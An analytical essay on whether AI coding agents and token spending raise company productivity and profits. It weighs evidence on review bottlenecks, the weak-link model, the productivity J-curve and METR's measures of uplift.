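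Hua's measure could easily have missed a gain. Developers merged 95% of the sampled pull requests themselves, usually without anyone else's approval, and the merge rate was already above 90% before Fable 5 existed, so it had little room to rise. A better model might also have made each change more useful without affecting the merge rate. Still, a company that pays more for the best model on every task would have trouble seeing the benefit in its pull requests. Together, the two results support Uber's practice of sending small tasks to cheaper models.

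### Overspending and lost learning

The strongest objection to rationing is that staff learn what agents can do by using them, so a company that cuts off their access may find that competitors have learned things it hasn't. Joe Mohen and Robert B. Cohen (2026), in *Our AI agent experience*, a Fortune opinion piece, argue that a company can correct overspending next quarter but can't recover from being left behind. Mohen chairs Neocortex Robotics and Cohen is chief executive of AI Economics. They write about "our portfolio companies", so they are also investors and probably gain if businesses use more AI.

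They think managers should compare what a finished piece of work costs before and after AI, instead of asking how many tokens each person needs. An agency quoted one of their companies $60,000 for a new website. Three employees who had never built one did it in three days, using a few hundred dollars of tokens. Even with nine days of salary included, the saving is very large if the company would otherwise have paid the agency. They also planned to hire several marketing staff at about $60,000 each, but hired one person at a much higher salary instead. They chose these two successes themselves, but unlike Macdonald's features, both examples include the price of the alternative.

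Rationing hardly matters for ordinary office work. Mohen and Cohen put the cost of 30 questions a day at about $6 a month. An employee earning $60,000 a year covers that cost by saving two and a half hours a year.

Caps affect the few people who use agents heavily. Constantin (2026) reported in *Tokenminimizing* that Meta and AT&T had joined Uber in limiting staff use by mid-June. In October the consultancy Accenture began funding $29 a month per person for Claude centrally and charging anything above that to projects, according to an internal announcement that the news site 404 Media obtained. Some employees had been spending $500 to $1,000. Accenture denies having set a firm limit. Neely (2026), who sells advice on AI governance, objects in *Govern AI value, not the token allowance (404 Media)* that a flat allowance gives too little to people who have learned to use the tools well and too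 much to everyone else. This assumes that heavy users are skilled, but careless use also runs up large bills.

The evidence that developers gain more from AI tools with practice is thin. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, an AI code editor, in early 2025. In METR's survey, people with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains, but people who gain more also have more reason to keep using them. Heavy use may also reduce how much a company's engineers learn. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents improved productivity but harmed understanding. Engineers who understand less of their own code may be slower to fix it later.

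Lost learning may also be easier to recover than Mohen and Cohen suggest. Tools change so quickly that much of what an engineer learns about this year's agents may not apply to next year's, and a company that starts late gets better tools at once. Uber's engineers took up Claude Code quickly, which doesn't prove they are skilled with it but suggests that a company can at least catch up on adoption fast. Mohen and Cohen's argument is stronger where the slow part is reorganising work around agents, which a company can't buy ready-made.

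Cutting back after overspending doesn't recover the money. If the dental software company let its 100 engineers spend at Uber's cap for one quarter, it would pay $900,000, or 18% of a year's profit. Uber can afford that experiment much more easily. A smaller company could learn most of the same things for less by giving a generous allowance to a few teams with hard problems and seeing what they finish. Uber's limit also leaves room to learn, as long as managers grant exceptions quickly. Accenture has written that some of its environments get hundreds of requests a day to lift individual limits.

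## The case that gains are real but stop at the steps people still do

Engineers can be right that agents save them a great deal of time even if Macdonald struggles to find extra features. An engineer may finish the code for a feature in half the time, but the company still has to review it, test it, fit it into the product and release it, and people do most of that work. Economists call this the weak-link hypothesis: if a product needs every step, the steps that have not sped up limit output. The most detailed evidence for it in software comes from Demirer and colleagues, who followed the effect of AI tools from lines of code to finished releases.

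### From 17 times the code to 1.3 times the releases

Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's internal data on Copilot to study more than 100,000 developers and three generations of tools: autocomplete in 2022, agents that a programmer supervises live, and agents that work alone. For Copilot's autocomplete and its supervised agent, they took each person's start date from Microsoft's records. For the other tools, they looked for traces in public code, such as the instruction file that Claude Code reads at the start of a session.

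The researchers compared the change in each adopter's weekly output from its earlier average with the change for a similarly active developer from one year earlier. The main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because people experiment heavily with a new tool at first. With supervised agents, commits rose 259% in the first week, and the increase settled at 109%. Agents that work alone had no comparison group, so the researchers divided the agents' output by the developer's earlier output.

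| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Agents working alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated | 1.3 times |

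The last column adds the three gains, which come from different groups of developers in different years, so the totals are rough. The release total leaves out agents that work alone, because the researchers could not separate the agents' part in a release from the developer's. But many developers in the supervised group used both kinds of agent, so their releases probably reflect some help from agents that work alone.

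The gain in releases also differed by tool. It was 29% for people who started using Claude Code and close to zero for those who started using OpenAI's Codex. The study cannot show whether the tools or their users caused the difference.

Each figure is an average of individual percentage changes, so an occasional contributor counts as much as a prolific one. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. Before adopting agents, adopters averaged about six commits a week, and many were occasional contributors to open-source projects. The 10% of developers who had previously committed most gained only about 12% in commits from supervised agents. The 10% whose projects had released most often had no measurable gain in releases. A company's full-time engineers probably resemble these busy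 groups more than the average adopter.

### How much of the release gain comes from the tools

To estimate how much bias comes from people adopting a tool just as they get busy, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two products that contain no AI. They detected no lasting effect from GitHub Pro, a paid subscription. Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, was associated with 23% more commits, compared with 109% more for supervised agents, so most of the gain in commits remains after allowing for a bias of that size.

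The evidence for a gain in releases is weaker. Adopters of supervised agents had 20% more releases, but Docker's adopters also had 12% more. Docker may itself help people release software, so the 12% is an upper limit on the bias. Subtracting all of it leaves about eight percentage points, which could be chance given the wide margins of error on the two estimates.

Spending on AI tools can pay off even when pass-through is weak. If the value of an engineer's work rose in line with releases, a 20% gain would cover the cost of two tools at Uber's cap, which is about 11% of the median American engineer's pay at Uber. An 8% gain would not cover that cost, but it would cover a typical bill of $250 a month several times over.

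Release counts are also a rough measure of output. For each week, the researchers counted how many of a developer's recent projects had put out at least one release. If the dental software company releases once a month and agents double the number of improvements in each release, the count stays the same. An engineer who works on one codebase all year can't raise the count either. Some of the shrinkage between commits and releases may therefore come from this counting method rather than a shortage of reviewers.

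### More apps without more use

Because a release is worth little if nobody uses it, Demirer and colleagues also tracked new software in four marketplaces. On Apple's App Store, developers published 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. On Google Play, new apps fell from more than 120,000 a month in 2020 to 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. The flow of new software did not speed up on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

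The researchers then added up how much each month's new apps were used in their first three months, based on ratings in Apple's store and downloads in Google's and Chrome's. Total use was roughly flat on the two phone stores and fell on Chrome, where it had also been falling before agents arrived. A larger share of new apps also attracted almost no users. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

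Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps mostly don't reach users. They suggest that the apps may be of lower quality, or that attention may be limited, because people have only so much time for apps and search rankings show only so many. They can't separate these two explanations with their data.

The authors also argue that the rising share of ignored apps rules out a gain from better choice, but their data don't establish this. If monthly releases doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number of apps reaching ten ratings would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. Some of those 2,800 extra apps might suit their users better than what they had before, even if total use stayed flat.

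The marketplace figures are indirect evidence for most companies that buy coding agents. The researchers counted apps new to the store, so an improvement to Uber's app would not appear. A large company also has existing customers, so it doesn't have to wait for strangers to find its next feature in a search ranking.

### Why unlimited code would give a limited gain

To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a series of stages. Each stage combines the output of the stage before with further effort, such as review, coordination and design decisions. If the earlier stage starts to produce *A* times as much and the effort at the next stage doesn't change, the next stage's output rises by this factor:

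gain = [θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight θ measures how much a stage's output depends on incoming work. If θ is 0.5, a 1% rise in incoming work raises output by about 0.5%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more incoming work can replace human effort. When σ is close to zero, the stage needs the two in fixed proportions, so each pull request needs its hour of review no matter how much code is waiting. When σ is 1 or more, enough extra code can make up for any shortage of reviewers.

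The paper's estimate of σ is 0.25, so ρ is −3. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, and agents multiply the code by ten, the next stage's output is multiplied by (0.5 × 10^(−3) + 0.5)^(−1/3), or 1.26. Applying the formula again gives a gain of 1.10 times one stage later. At σ = 1 the formula reduces to *A*^θ, and the two gains would be 3.16 times and 1.78 times.

| σ (with θ = 0.5) | Twice the code | Ten times the code | Ten times the code, one stage later | Unlimited code |
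|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.29 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 1.78 | no limit |

There is a limit because ρ is negative whenever σ is below 1. As *A* grows, *A*^ρ shrinks towards zero, and only the human part of the formula, (1 − θ)^(1/ρ), remains. With σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.5, that part equals 1.26. Output can rise at first because people had been waiting for code part of the time, but once they never wait, more code adds nothing.

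Under these assumptions, a company that doubles its code output gets a 21% gain at the next stage, and increasing output to ten times the original level adds only five percentage points more. If that is roughly right, the first tokens an engineer uses are worth far more than the last, which is a reason to prefer a generous cap to unlimited use.

### How far to trust the model

Demirer and colleagues estimated θ and σ from autocomplete alone, because it helps only with writing lines of code. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which brings the formula within nine percentage points of autocomplete's measured gain at every later stage. For supervised agents, the formula predicts a 32% rise in commits and a 9% rise in releases, but the measured gains were 109% and 20%. They take the gap as a sign that agents also help directly with later stages, for instance by summarising a change for its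 reviewer.

Autocomplete provides weak support for the estimate because its gains resemble Docker's. Autocomplete was associated with 228% more lines changed, 36% more commits and 10% more releases, compared with 183%, 23% and 12% for Docker. The fitted values may therefore partly reflect how any developer's busy period appears in GitHub's records. However, autocomplete's gain in commits is in line with the 26% gain in completed tasks from the earlier randomised experiments. The authors call the model highly stylised and its parameters suggestive. The limit on the gain is also very sensitive to σ. With θ at 0.5, unlimited code raises the next stage's output by 26% if σ is 0.25 and eightfold if σ is 0.75. The evidence for diminishing returns is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular limit.

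The formula also holds human effort fixed, although engineers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it. In the example with ten times the code and θ = 0.5, also doubling the effort at the next stage multiplies output by about 2.5 instead of 1.26. Once code is plentiful, output rises almost in proportion to the effort people put into the later stages. A manager who moves an engineer's freed hours into review and testing may gain more than one who buys more tokens. The developers in the study were free to shift their time this way, but their releases still rose only modestly.

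### What the study leaves out

The study covers only public code. According to GitHub's internal data for November 2025, the researchers' method found 24% of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agent, because the rest used it only on private projects. The method captured 73% of the use by the people it did find, so the estimates may describe those developers fairly well. The sample also covers adoption only through December 2025, before much stronger models came out.

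Another gap is quality, which the researchers could judge only from ratings and downloads. Agents could help a team fix more faults before each release or let more faults through, and the release count wouldn't change in either case.

The largest omission for a buyer is software that a company writes for its own use. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the function with coding agents. Such tools never appear in an app store, and the savings can add directly to profit. The survey doesn't show how much money the organisations saved or whether their tools were reliable. The paper also finds that purchased software had gained share in American investment, so any shift away from buying is still too small to see in national figures. A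 company that builds its own tool also has to check and maintain it, so the same human steps become a running cost.

### Whether review has become the bottleneck

Companies that sell engineering-analytics and testing software can see inside private codebases, and most of their figures fit the weak-link account, though they also sell products to managers who worry about bottlenecks. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) covers two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. It compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest. In the high-use quarters, developers completed 34% more tasks and merged 16% more pull requests. The median time work spent in review rose by 441.5%, and teams merged 31% more pull requests without any review. Deployments, when new code goes live, fell by 11.7%, though about a tenth of the data covered them.

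Faros had no comparison group, so its figures include the effect of anything else that changed between those quarters. Its review times come from project-management tools, where a ticket can sit in the review column while nobody looks at it. The vendor's own finding that developers finished 66% more epics, which are large features that take a team several weeks, also fits the weak-link account badly. If the later stages were limiting the gains, the number of finished epics should have grown least. But teams decide what counts as an epic, and they may have started to define smaller ones.

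CircleCI, which sells software that builds and tests code automatically, found a similar split in 28 million automated runs, according to an article from the technical publisher O'Reilly. Overall activity rose 59%, but for the median team, activity on the main branch, the shared version that releases normally come from, fell 7%. The article also cites Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic, who said in June that writing code rarely slows her team any more and that the bottlenecks are now verification, code review and security. Her team still finds these steps slow even though Anthropic has good reason to speed them up.

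Academic studies of public code show more mixed results. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code, a far smaller difference than the vendors' figures suggest. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, possibly because each attempted less.

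Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, also found that agents' pull requests merged several times faster. The share merged with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for human work. This is the opposite of the trend in the vendor's data. They warn that such results can reverse with reasonable changes in analysis, such as whether to count the developer who launched the agent as a reviewer. For 40% of agents' pull requests, that developer was the only person who looked, compared with 22% for pull requests that people wrote.

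This may explain much of the disagreement. A person who runs a public project alone can merge an agent's work in minutes, while a company usually wants a colleague's approval. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) shows both patterns among agents' pull requests that changed a program along with the settings for running it. Between 43% and 56% of them, depending on the sample, merged without outside review, in a median of less than 31 minutes. Those that were reviewed waited roughly 16 to 50 hours, so an average across the two groups would describe neither.

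### Whether agents are already loosening the constraint

In Demirer and colleagues' model, a later stage speeds up if people put more hours into it, if they can review more of an agent's output per hour, or if agents take over the stage entirely. A gain also raises releases more when it comes at a later stage. With the paper's fitted values, doubling the lines of code raises releases by about 8%, while doubling the number of pull requests raises them by about 25%, because fewer stages remain after it. The measured gains already show some of this shift toward later stages. Agents that work alone raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%, since they open pull requests themselves.

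Agents now review a lot of code too. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) reports that GitHub's Copilot has done more than 60 million reviews, and that more than one in five reviews on the platform involves an agent. At Anthropic, an AI reviewer raised the share of pull requests that got a substantive review from 16% to 54%. Anthropic sells that reviewer, and the figure measures how much code got a proper check, not how fast the code shipped.

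*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that at a company that had ordered its developers to double their output, AI review and automatic approval shortened the wait for many pull requests, while the share that the company later reversed stayed stable. But in Faros' data, review times rose even though agents already reviewed a quarter of all pull requests. A before-and-after comparison can't show whether the delays would have been longer without the agents.

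None of this evidence shows whether the time saved in review leads to more releases. In Demirer and colleagues' data, agents working alone could not publish releases, and agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests that Faros recorded. There is therefore very little data available on companies where agents write, check and ship code while people only supervise.

Osmani, who maintains popular open-source projects, uses agents to sort incoming proposals by risk but personally decides what to merge. He argues that people should remain accountable, choose what to build, and approve changes that could do serious harm. An agent checks the code in front of it and rarely notices a requirement that nobody wrote down. Agents may also share blind spots, especially if one company's models both write and review the code, though using different reviewers can help. In a test that Osmani describes,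 an engineer ran four AI reviewers on 146 pull requests. Of all the places in the code that they flagged, 93% were flagged by only one reviewer, and each reviewer was good at finding a different kind of problem.

Companies can also leave some checking until after release. The O'Reilly article advises giving a change to 1% of users first, watching for problems and withdrawing it quickly if something breaks. This suits a consumer app better than the dental software company's calendar, where even a few lost appointments would drive customers away.

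Better models may help by writing code that needs less checking. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits held steady for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a stronger model in November 2025. Demirer and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the model rather than to users' practice. The rise shows that agents produce more code as they improve, but it would be evidence of easier review only if those users' releases also rose.

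### Work with fewer steps

In other kinds of work, how much of the saving reaches the company depends on how many steps follow the one that AI speeds up. When a chatbot resolves a customer's question, almost nothing else has to happen, so most of the saving can reach the company. When a law firm uses AI to draft a contract in an hour instead of a day, a partner still has to read it, the client still has to agree to it, and the other side's lawyers still work at their own pace.

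Book publishing on Amazon has few steps between writing and sale. Research that Demirer and colleagues cite found that new releases there tripled between 2022 and 2025 and average quality fell, but readers still gained from the many niche titles. That gain sets Amazon apart from the app stores. Whether extra output finds buyers may depend as much on the market as on the number of human steps before sale.

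## The case that the gain is real but will reach the accounts later

Companies have arranged work so that a contract waits for a partner to read it and a pull request waits for a reviewer, but they can change this. They can release low-risk code changes after automatic tests, retrain people who used to write most of the code, and let the engineers closest to a product approve its changes. Reorganizing this way takes staff time now and pays off later, if at all. Supporters of this view think profit has not risen yet because companies are still paying for the reorganization.

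### The Solow paradox and the return on computers

Economists had a similar argument about computers. In 1987 Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity growth had dropped from 2.9% between 1948 and 1973 to 1.1% afterwards, as Rogelberg (2026) recounts in *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity*. Growth picked up again between 1995 and 2005.

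The first common explanation that Triplett (1999) reviews in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* is that computers were still a small share of the economy's capital. This may have been part of the answer, because a small share can pay off well without moving a national figure much.

Studies of individual companies did find a return. *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) examined 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Computers added about as much to output as an ordinary investment would over one year, and up to five times as much over five to seven years. The same economists' earlier review, *Beyond Computation*, concluded that the value of computers depended heavily on what else a firm did, such as redesigning its processes, training its staff and changing who made decisions. Economists call these complementary investments because they and the computers make each other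 more valuable.

The history of computers is good evidence that returns can grow for years. It is weaker evidence that a good investment can earn no return at first, since the firms in the study earned a normal return within a year.

### How the J-curve works

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, attribute part of the delay to measurement. They study total factor productivity, which compares output with all the labour and capital used to produce it. When a company adopts a major new technology, it moves some staff from their usual work to redesigning how the work is done. Their pay counts as a cost, but the new process doesn't count as output, because the company doesn't sell it or list it as an asset, so recorded productivity falls. Once the process is in use, output rises, but the accounts include no extra capital to explain the rise, so recorded productivity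 is higher than actual productivity. On a graph, the dip and later climb look roughly like a J.

Suppose a firm of 100 people produces $20 million a year. Ten of them spend two years redesigning the firm's work around AI agents. The new process then raises everyone's output by an assumed 6% and goes out of date after five years.

| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Years 3 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on ordinary work | 100 | 90 | 100 |
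| Recorded output per year | $20 million | $18 million | $21.2 million |
| Unrecorded redesign work per year | none | $2 million | none |
| Recorded output per employee | $200,000 | $180,000 | $212,000 |

In the first two years the staff are as productive as before, but recorded productivity is 10% lower because they spend a tenth of their time building something the accounts leave out. Payroll stays the same, so profit falls by $2 million a year. From the third year, recorded productivity is 6% above its starting point, but the firm is wearing out a $4 million asset. If the asset loses $800,000 of value a year and the firm needs a 10% return on the $4 million, using it costs $1.2 million in the third year. That equals the whole gain, so total factor productivity has not really changed. The owners, who care more about the cash, recover their $4 million during the sixth year and are $2 million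 ahead by the end of the seventh.

A firm that buys the same tools but assigns nobody to redesign has a much smaller dip because it pays only for the tools. The J-curve gives that firm no reason to expect a rise later.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also derive the size of the error for a whole economy. In simplified form, it is:

true growth − recorded growth = (*m* − 1) × *s* × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

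Here *s* is recorded investment in the technology as a share of output, and *m* is the total value, including hidden assets, that comes with each recorded dollar. Suppose *s* is 2% and *m* is 3. If investment grows 40% a year and the stock of capital grows 15%, recorded productivity growth is one percentage point too low. If investment growth later slows to 5% while the stock still grows 15%, recorded growth is 0.4 points too high. Recorded growth is therefore too low only while investment grows faster than the stock, which can't continue forever.

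They estimate *m* from share prices, reasoning that investors pay for assets that accountants leave out. An earlier study they cite found that investors valued each dollar of a firm's computers at up to $11.80, with a standard error of about $4. After adjusting for hidden assets tied to computers and software, they estimate that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official figure. The method assumes that investors are right, and a bubble would also raise *m*. Shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose by more than 600% after it announced that it would become "NewBird AI".

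### Tests on companies that use AI

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of the J-curve for AI. The researchers worked with the Census Bureau on a mandatory survey of American manufacturing plants. It covered about 28,500 plants, of which 22.8% used any AI in 2021, according to their companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026).

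McElheran and colleagues compared plants that used more AI with similar plants that used less, allowing for size, industry, equipment, other software and management practices. Plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had 1.33% lower total factor productivity. Because better-run plants may adopt AI first and hide part of the loss, they also made an indirect comparison based on whether managers said a lack of AI expertise had held them back. This gave a loss of 44%, but they don't treat it as typical because it describes only plants whose decision to use AI depended on having that expertise, about 3% of the sample. In a separate set of about 55,000 firms, they compared each firm with itself between 2012 and 2017 and found a loss of about 2%.

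The later rise appears in the same set of firms. Those that used AI in 2017 and were still in business in 2021 had faster growth in sales, employment and labour productivity over those four years. Among younger plants, labour productivity grew about 2% more for each standard-deviation increase in AI use.

The researchers also linked the losses to changes at the plants that adopted AI, which held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Older plants lost the most, and McElheran and colleagues calculate that about half of those plants' loss came from dropping management practices that had worked, such as reviewing performance figures with front-line workers. These losses were real, so the accounts were largely right to show them. They differ from the hidden asset in the original theory, although a company could recover in either case.

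The study does not establish how large the eventual return will be. Adopters that went out of business before 2021 are missing from the growth figures, which probably makes the recovery look better than it was. The researchers could not see when each firm started using AI or when its gains overtook its losses. They also studied tools such as machine vision and predictive maintenance, before generative AI spread. A software team has no production line to disrupt, so its dip could be smaller and shorter.

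Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in profits in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*. They had an AI model read the annual reports of 510 large American companies from 2016 to 2025 and score each company's use of AI from 1 to 5. Outside technology, companies in the early stages of adopting AI had net profit margins 2 to 3 percentage points lower than companies with little or no AI, while companies that had built it deeply into their operations had margins 12.6 points higher.

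The 12.6 points can't all be due to AI, since the average margin in the sample was only 12%. Only 19 companies outside technology had reached the deepest stage. Yu and colleagues also warn that successful companies may be able to afford more AI. The early dip was no longer statistically significant when they compared companies within the same sector and year. They found no link between AI use and revenue per employee, which should eventually rise if AI makes staff more productive.

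Other firms seem to gain without a dip. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, covers more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. The researchers assigned each European firm the adoption rate of similar American firms, to avoid comparing firms that chose AI with firms that didn't. They estimate that AI raised labour productivity by 4% in the short run, and that firms could gain more by also investing in software, data and training. They attribute the gain to more capital per worker. Firms had to pay for that capital, so the effect on profit was probably smaller. This doesn't contradict the factory results, which concern output relative to capital as well as labour, but it does show that a gain doesn't have to follow a weak first year.

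The choice of starting date can also produce a J-curve. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) reports one at American banks, whose return on assets was falling before they first mentioned generative AI in their filings and rose by 0.4 percentage points in the quarter when they did. New tools could hardly have raised returns that quickly, so banks may simply mention AI when their results are improving.

### What happens when only the reorganisation differs

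The best evidence that reorganisation matters comes from a randomised experiment on 515 fast-growing startups, reported in *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026). According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, all of the startups received AI credits, access to the best models and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied examples of how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended general workshops on running a business.

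The startups that saw the examples found 44% more uses for AI and completed 12% more tasks. They were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. Since both groups had the same tools, the difference came from what the first group learned about using them.

The revenue result calls for caution because most of the gain went to the top tenth of startups, and many of these firms were very small. One firm's revenue went from nothing to $40,000 during the ten-week programme. The gains also came within weeks, which supports the claim about complementary investment better than the claim about long delays. A startup has few old routines to undo, and McElheran and colleagues also found that younger firms did better.

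*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that software teams still need to invest in precise specifications, checking and rules for governing AI-written code. It places AI-assisted programming at the bottom of the J-curve, an interpretation nobody can confirm until the curve starts to rise.

### Whether delay can excuse any result

In the example of 100 people, the first two years look the same whether the redesign later succeeds or fails. A company can therefore present any bad result as the bottom of a J-curve. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) warns against assuming that gains will follow whenever early performance is weak. Solow's paradox is also a selective precedent, because people remember computers and electricity and forget the technologies that never produced gains.

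Some supporters give dates for the gain. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) places the costs in the first 12 to 18 months and the value over 24 to 42 months. For Uber, whose engineers took up Claude Code in large numbers in early 2026, the full value would arrive between early 2028 and the summer of 2029. But these dates are the author's calibration, and the same paper notes that the delay for a major technology can last 20 to 30 years. With a delay that long, an executive's claim that profits will come later could not be disproved for decades.

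Finance chiefs' survey answers suggest a lag of about a year, according to Estrada (2026) in *CFOs believe AI is paying off. Researchers aren’t so sure*. John Graham, a Duke University finance professor who worked on the survey, told Estrada that companies should be much more cautious if they can't show a return over three or four years.

A company can answer the objection by committing to a forecast in advance. The firm in the example knows that it is spending $4 million on redesign and expects the result to last five years, so it needs at least $800,000 a year in return, or 4% more output, starting in the third year. If output has not risen by the end of the fourth year, the redesign has probably failed. A company that doesn't know how many people are working on redesign has no basis for such a forecast, and little reason to think it is on a J-curve.

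### Whether tokens build anything that lasts

Yu and colleagues found little connection between AI use and capital spending. They explain this by saying that most companies pay for AI as a running cost. A factory still has a machine the year after buying it, but a token is used up as soon as the model processes it, so sceptics can fairly ask what a company owns after a year of large token bills.

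Electricity is used up, as AI tokens are, but factories gained from it over decades because, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues note, it took a generation to redesign their layouts around it, and those layouts lasted. Similarly, an agent can write tests, an internal tool or documentation that saves work for years. Tokens used on a summary that someone reads once leave nothing behind, so whether the spending pays off later depends on what a company's staff use them for.

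This reply deals with the accounting, but the company still has to pay for tokens every year. If the firm of 100 people spends $250 per person per month, its AI bill comes to $2.1 million over seven years, slightly more than its $2 million gain, so the 6% improvement no longer covers the full cost. The gain also depends on the new process lasting. If better agents make it obsolete after two years instead of five, the firm recovers only $2.4 million of its $4 million, even before the token bill. Redesign that suits any agent, such as clearer specifications or faster testing, is safer than redesign built around how one model behaves.

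### What would show up if the gain is only delayed

If the gain is only delayed, then among companies with similar AI bills, those that put more staff time into training and redesigning work should have lower profits at first and higher profits later. If the tools bring no gain, those companies' profits should stay lower, because they also paid for the redesign. A researcher could test this with payroll records and project codes, but few companies record redesign hours separately.

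If the gain is only delayed, software releases should also gradually catch up with commits among people who have used agents for two or three years, and reviewers should need fewer hours for each release. If the steps people do set a fixed limit, neither measure should improve. Researchers would need to follow the same teams over time, since early adopters may have been better companies to begin with.

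If the redesign has created a lasting asset, output per person should also stay above its old level after the redesign team returns to ordinary work. If output falls back as soon as the extra attention ends, the earlier rise probably came from enthusiasm or pressure to show results. Companies that began reorganising in 2024 and 2025 will reach Graham's limit of three or four years between 2027 and 2029.

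## Whether the extra work is worth as much as the old work

Spending on AI can pay off later only if the work that staff do with it today turns out to be worth something. Much of that work is new, because engineers shift toward refactors, documentation updates, tests and small internal tools once agents make them quick to do. Engineers used to skip many of these tasks because they took too long and because each was worth little.

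### Three measures of the gain

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), a mathematical note for METR, uses "uplift" for the factor by which AI raises productivity, and shows that it takes three different values depending on which tasks a researcher looks at. In the note's model, a worker with a fixed number of hours decides how many of each kind of task to do. For each kind, a task takes *t*₀ hours without AI and *t*₁ with it, and the worker does *x*₀ tasks before AI is available and *x*₁ afterwards. Σ means a sum over all kinds of task, and *u* is the worker's objective, a score for how good the worker considers each mix of tasks.

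uplift on old tasks = Σ*t*₀*x*₀ / Σ*t*₁*x*₀

uplift in value = *u*(*x*₁) / *u*(*x*₀)

uplift on new tasks = Σ*t*₀*x*₁ / Σ*t*₁*x*₁

Uplift on old tasks is how much AI speeds up the work people did before they had it, and uplift on new tasks is how much it speeds up the work they do now. Cunningham and Whitfill show that uplift in value lies between the two.

METR illustrates this with an engineer who works eight hours a day and finishes four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still splits the day evenly between them, and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests. The old workload took eight hours and would take six with AI, an uplift of 33%. The new workload takes eight hours and would have taken 12 without AI, an uplift of 50%. METR assumes that the value of the work to the engineer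 is the square root of documents times pull requests, which rises from 4 to about 5.66, or 41%.

The order of the three numbers follows from the engineer's choices. With AI, the engineer could have kept the old mix and done a third more of everything, but chose four documents and eight pull requests instead. That choice must be worth at least as much, so value must have risen by at least 33%. Without AI, the engineer could have done two-thirds of the new workload in eight hours, but chose four documents and four pull requests. Two-thirds of the new workload is therefore worth no more than the old workload, so the full new workload is worth at most 50% more.

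Economists have long used the same argument to measure the cost of living, with prices in place of hours. The Laspeyres index tracks the price of the old shopping basket and overstates the rise in living costs, because shoppers switch to whatever has become relatively cheap. The Paasche index tracks the new basket and understates the rise. The true figure, which the economist Konüs described in 1924, lies between them. Measuring uplift on old tasks is like tracking the old basket, so it misses what workers gain by switching to tasks that AI has sped up.

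The range widens when AI speeds up some tasks much more than others. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes one hour either way, the three uplifts are 67%, 124% and 200%.

The difference between uplift on old tasks and uplift on new tasks helps to explain why METR's studies had such different results. The trial that METR began in August 2025 missed many of the tasks that AI speeds up most, so it came closer to measuring uplift on old tasks. METR's analysis of Claude Code sessions came closer to measuring uplift on new tasks, and the gap between speed and value in METR's survey fits the same pattern. Epoch AI, another research group, treats its estimates of how long people would have needed to write AI-assisted code as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

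### Cadillac tasks

Uplift on new tasks can exceed the gain in value by any factor if people do those tasks only because AI has made them faster. METR calls these Cadillac tasks. *Formal Uplift* describes how one of its two authors began building personal apps with Claude Code once a model could produce a working app in one attempt. Apps that would have taken months now took minutes, which felt like a huge gain. But the author had built almost none before, which suggests that the apps were worth little compared with the time they would have taken.

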